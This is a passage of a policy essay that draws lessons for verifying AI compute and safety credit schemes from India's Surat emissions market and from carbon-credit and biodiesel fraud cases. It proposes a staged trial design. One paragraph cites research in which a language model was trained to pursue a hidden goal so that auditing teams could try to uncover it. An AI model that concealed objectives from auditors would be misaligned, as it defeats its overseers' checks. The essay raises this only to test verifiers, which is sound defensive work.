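Both groups had to install monitors that measured their emissions continuously. An earlier trial found that the monitors alone had no effect on pollution, because the regulator could legally punish a plant only on the basis of samples inspectors took in person. In the market, the monitor's readings determined how many permits a plant owed.

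Each permit covered one kilogram of particulates and expired after four to six weeks. The regulator gave away 80% of the permits in proportion to the plants' capacity and auctioned the rest. Plants could then trade permits, and the regulator kept the price between 5 and 100 rupees. The first cap of 280 tonnes a month assumed that every plant ran at full capacity and polluted up to the legal limit. Once the monitors provided better figures, the regulator lowered the cap in steps to 170 tonnes.

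Before trading began, each plant had to pay a deposit. For most plants this was 200,000 rupees (about \$2,800), far more than they would spend on permits. A plant without enough permits lost 200 rupees from its deposit for every kilogram it was short and had to top the deposit up. The permit price never rose above 16 rupees per kilogram, so evasion could save money only if the chance of being caught was below 8%. Switching off the monitor didn't help either, because the regulator filled gaps in the data with estimates that became harsher as more data went missing.

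Two plants held too few permits in the first period. One had emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456, and hadn't paid its deposit. The regulator ordered it to close and let it reopen two weeks later, after it paid a penalty of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

Over ten periods, plants held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market began, only 66% of the same plants had met the old pollution limits, although the two figures measure compliance with different rules. The regulator also gave extra permits to plants that had stayed closed after the COVID lockdown and been charged for missing data. Without those permits, plants would have held enough 97% of the time.

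Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the control plants. Part of this reduction came from a cap that turned out to be stricter than the old limits, rather than from trading. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market cut the cost of reaching a given level of pollution by 11%. This estimate covers only running costs, which they inferred from the prices at which plants offered to buy and sell permits. Monitoring cost about \$5,000 per plant a year. They estimate that the longer lives from cleaner air were worth at least 25 times the cost of the market.

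The researchers helped to design the market and sat on its oversight committee. Random assignment protects the comparison between plants, but a regulator without a team of economists might not run the market as well. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is now setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, and quotes a sceptic who thinks such trading may take years to make an appreciable difference in India.

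### Which of these conditions AI could meet

| Condition in Surat | AI compute | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| A meter measures the traded unit continuously | Partly, at known data centres | No |
| Missing data counts against the company | Yes, by treating unlogged chips as fully used | Partly, by treating untested uses as failures |
| The measurement leads to a fine under a fixed rule | Possible with a new law | Difficult, because honest verifiers disagree |
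| The regulator holds a deposit | Yes | Yes |
| No company dominates trading | No | No |
| Companies can improve cheaply with equipment they already have | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The rule on missing data would be easy to copy. If a developer lost 30 days of logs for 12,000 chips, the regulator could charge it for 8.64 million GPU-hours, the most those chips could have run, which would give the developer a good reason to keep its logs. But chips are easier to hide than factory chimneys, and the rule can't cover chips that the regulator doesn't know about.

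The small number of developers is a bigger obstacle. In Surat, 95% of plants each received less than 1% of the permits. No plant could hold more than 3% of the cap or one and a half times its initial allocation, whichever was greater. If five AI developers each received 20% of the permits, the same rule would let one of them hold 30%. That developer could refuse to sell its spare permits to a rival that needed them for a training run.

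The Surat plants could also cut pollution cheaply because the law had already made them buy filters and other equipment, which many weren't using properly. A developer short of compute permits may have no such easy improvement and may have to postpone a model.

Greenstone and colleagues describe an earlier particulate market in Chile that traded boiler capacity because regulators couldn't measure emissions well enough. A plant that installed a filter or switched to cleaner fuel got no benefit, and the market eventually closed. Plain compute permits have the same weakness if their purpose is safety, because a developer that improves its safeguards still needs the same number of permits.

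### The stove surveys

C-Quest Capital distributed efficient cooking stoves in Africa and Southeast Asia and sold carbon credits for the fuel they saved. The number of credits depended on surveys, in which the company asked households how much fuel they used and counted how many stoves still worked.

In October 2024, American prosecutors charged the company's former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami, with fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, surveys in Malawi and Zambia had shown only about half the expected savings. The executives allegedly agreed to change the results and had an outsider fill in new survey forms to match. Employees allegedly repaired or rebuilt stoves in the survey samples and reported them as working.

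A company can cheat an audit with little work by repairing only the items in the sample. Suppose only 6,000 of 10,000 stoves work, and a survey covers 100 of them. By repairing the roughly 40 broken stoves in the sample, the company can claim credits for all 10,000. An inspector who later visited the same 100 homes would find nothing wrong. The check fails because the company knows which stoves are in the sample and can reach them first. A verifier of compute or safety claims should therefore choose its sample after the developer has locked its records, and keep the choice secret until it arrives.

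C-Quest itself disclosed the alleged fraud, and the Justice Department says it hadn't known about the misconduct before. Verra then suspended the company's projects, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Former C-Quest CEO Newcombe Charged With Carbon Credit Fraud* (2024). Prosecutors decided not to charge the company because it had cooperated and agreed to cancel as many credits as it had wrongly obtained. Investment Executive reported that the company also settled with the CFTC, in the agency's first case alleging fraud in the voluntary carbon market.

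The former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty. A spokesperson for Newcombe denied the charges, according to OPIS's *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives*. The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* records no verdict, so the allegations against him and Goswami remain unproven.

Insiders can greatly reduce the penalty a scheme needs. In the earlier example, audits caught 8% of false claims. If there were also a 20% chance that an employee would report the lie, the combined chance of detection would be about 26%, and the necessary penalty would fall from \$500 million to about \$150 million. An AI scheme could encourage reports by rewarding whistleblowers and being more lenient with companies that confess.

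Fraud law doesn't fix bad rules, though. Prosecutors accuse the executives of obtaining credits that the issuer's own method didn't allow, but other stove projects could honestly follow lax methods and still receive far too many credits.

### The biodiesel that nobody made

In the United States, biodiesel producers earn credits for each gallon they make, and fuel companies buy the credits to meet legal quotas. Gallons are as easy to measure as GPU-hours, yet people have claimed credits for millions of dollars' worth of biodiesel that they never made.

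Christopher Burdett owned a biodiesel company in Fort Pierce, Florida. He and his general manager, Royce Gillham, vastly overstated its production. When auditors asked for more information, the two men gave them false details about the company's fuel and customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced 18 Months Prison Biofuel Fraud Conspiracy*. The auditors had asked about the right things, but a dishonest owner can invent the answers, so they would have learned more from the customers and raw material suppliers. The equivalent for AI would be to get electricity readings from the utility and chip sales from the manufacturer.

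Courts sentenced Gillham to 37 months in prison and Burdett to 18. Their scheme generated more than \$7 million in false fuel credits and sought another \$6 million in tax credits. OPIS's *Florida Man to Serve 18 Months, Pay $3 Million for Biodiesel Fraud* reports that Burdett had to pay about \$2.86 million in restitution and a \$150,000 fine. Since these payments totalled less than half the value of the fuel credits, the main deterrent was prison. Buyers of false credits can also lose money, because the programme doesn't normally accept an invalid credit even from a company that bought it in good faith.

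Real fuel can also support false credits. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, describes how the company Washakie bought biodiesel for which other producers had already claimed credits. Its conspirators exported the fuel, altered the transport documents, and brought it back as raw material for "new" biodiesel. Over the course of the fraud, Washakie sold about \$65 million of false credits. An inspector who only measured the tanks would have missed this, because the fuel was there. Fraudsters could similarly report one set of compute job logs under two companies' names, and a verifier could detect this only by comparing both companies' logs.

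### A trial for an AI scheme

The operators of an AI scheme should find out how often its checks fail before anyone can profit from the failures. The Surat regulator held two practice periods in which plants traded with fake money, mainly to teach them the rules. An AI trial would need more stages, because nobody yet knows how accurate the verifiers are. The thresholds below are suggestions, and the standard-setter should publish its own before the trial starts.

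| Stage | What happens | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow accounting | Developers report compute and receive practice permits with no value | Gaps between logs and electricity use, and errors in the baselines | Verifiers can't explain a gap of more than 5% |
| Blind comparison | Two verifiers assess the same systems separately | How closely their results agree | Their ratings have a correlation below 0.9 |
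| Planted errors | The organisers insert known errors into records and models | Errors found and false alarms | Detection is too low for any penalty that developers could pay |
| Limited trading | Developers trade up to 5% of their permits for real money | Results of a second audit after every sale | A developer has hidden a data centre, or one seller dominates |

Shadow accounting is a rare chance to test baselines. Before the year begins, the standard-setter records a secret baseline for each developer. Nobody earns anything for saving compute that year, so the developers' actual use shows what they would have used without credits. If the baselines are typically wrong by 5 million GPU-hours, the scheme shouldn't reward a saving of less than 10 million. The scheme could still go ahead with plain permits, which need no baseline. The organisers would have to promise not to use that year's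 figures to set later baselines, or developers would have a reason to waste compute.

In the blind comparison, neither verifier should know the other's result or be able to discuss the case. Suppose the correct risk multipliers of different systems vary with a standard deviation of $s$, and each verifier makes independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is then

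$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If both $s$ and $\sigma$ are 0.1, the correlation is 0.5, so half the variation in the ratings is error. The two verifiers would differ by about 0.11 on average, worth about \$11 million to the developer in the earlier example. Reducing the share of error to a tenth requires a correlation of 0.9, and so a $\sigma$ of no more than about 0.03. If the verifiers can't be this accurate, the safety rating shouldn't affect anything that developers can trade.

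The comparison needs many systems. With 30 systems, an observed correlation of 0.9 is still compatible with a true value of 0.8. Five developers could provide that many if each submitted six versions of its models. The organisers should also compare the verifiers' average ratings, because two verifiers' ratings can correlate perfectly even if one always gives a multiplier 0.1 lower.

Two verifiers can agree and both be wrong, so the trial needs planted errors. With the developers' help, the organisers could delete the logs of some chips, label a training run as customer service, or submit a model with one of its filters switched off. They should leave other records untouched to see how often the verifiers raise false alarms.

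For safety tests, the organisers could train a model to hide a fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, did not. An AI credit scheme could repeat the exercise to decide how much access its verifiers need.

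The share of planted errors that verifiers find is an estimate of $d$ in the penalty calculation. If they find 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 10% of claims audited, the penalty needed to deter a \$40 million fraud could then be from \$424 million to \$710 million. If they find 80 of 100, the range narrows to \$458–565 million. The real detection rate will probably be lower, because a developer with \$40 million at stake will hide its fraud more carefully than an organiser hides planted errors. Paying a separate team for every planted error that the verifiers miss would make the test more realistic.

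The stopping rule follows from the same formula. Suppose the regulator could realistically collect at most \$200 million and audits half of all claims. Lying is then unprofitable only if audits detect more than 40% of false claims. If verifiers find 30% of the planted errors, the regulator must audit more claims, demand larger deposits or abandon trading.

Developers would use real money only in the last stage, when each has paid a deposit and can trade up to 5% of its permits. If the cap is 1,000 units, at most 50 could be traded, which limits the damage from false claims. There are too few companies to put half of them in a control group, as the Surat trial did, so this trial can't show whether trading reduces compute or makes it cheaper to comply. But the organisers could randomly choose which data centres receive unannounced visits, and check whether developers report their compute differently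 where they know no inspector will come.

Companies that have paid for permits will oppose any decision to end the trial. The body that decides should therefore earn nothing from trading, and every permit should expire after a few weeks, as in Surat. If the verifiers fail, the organisers can then end the trial when the current permits expire, so that stopping doesn't make anyone's permits worthless.
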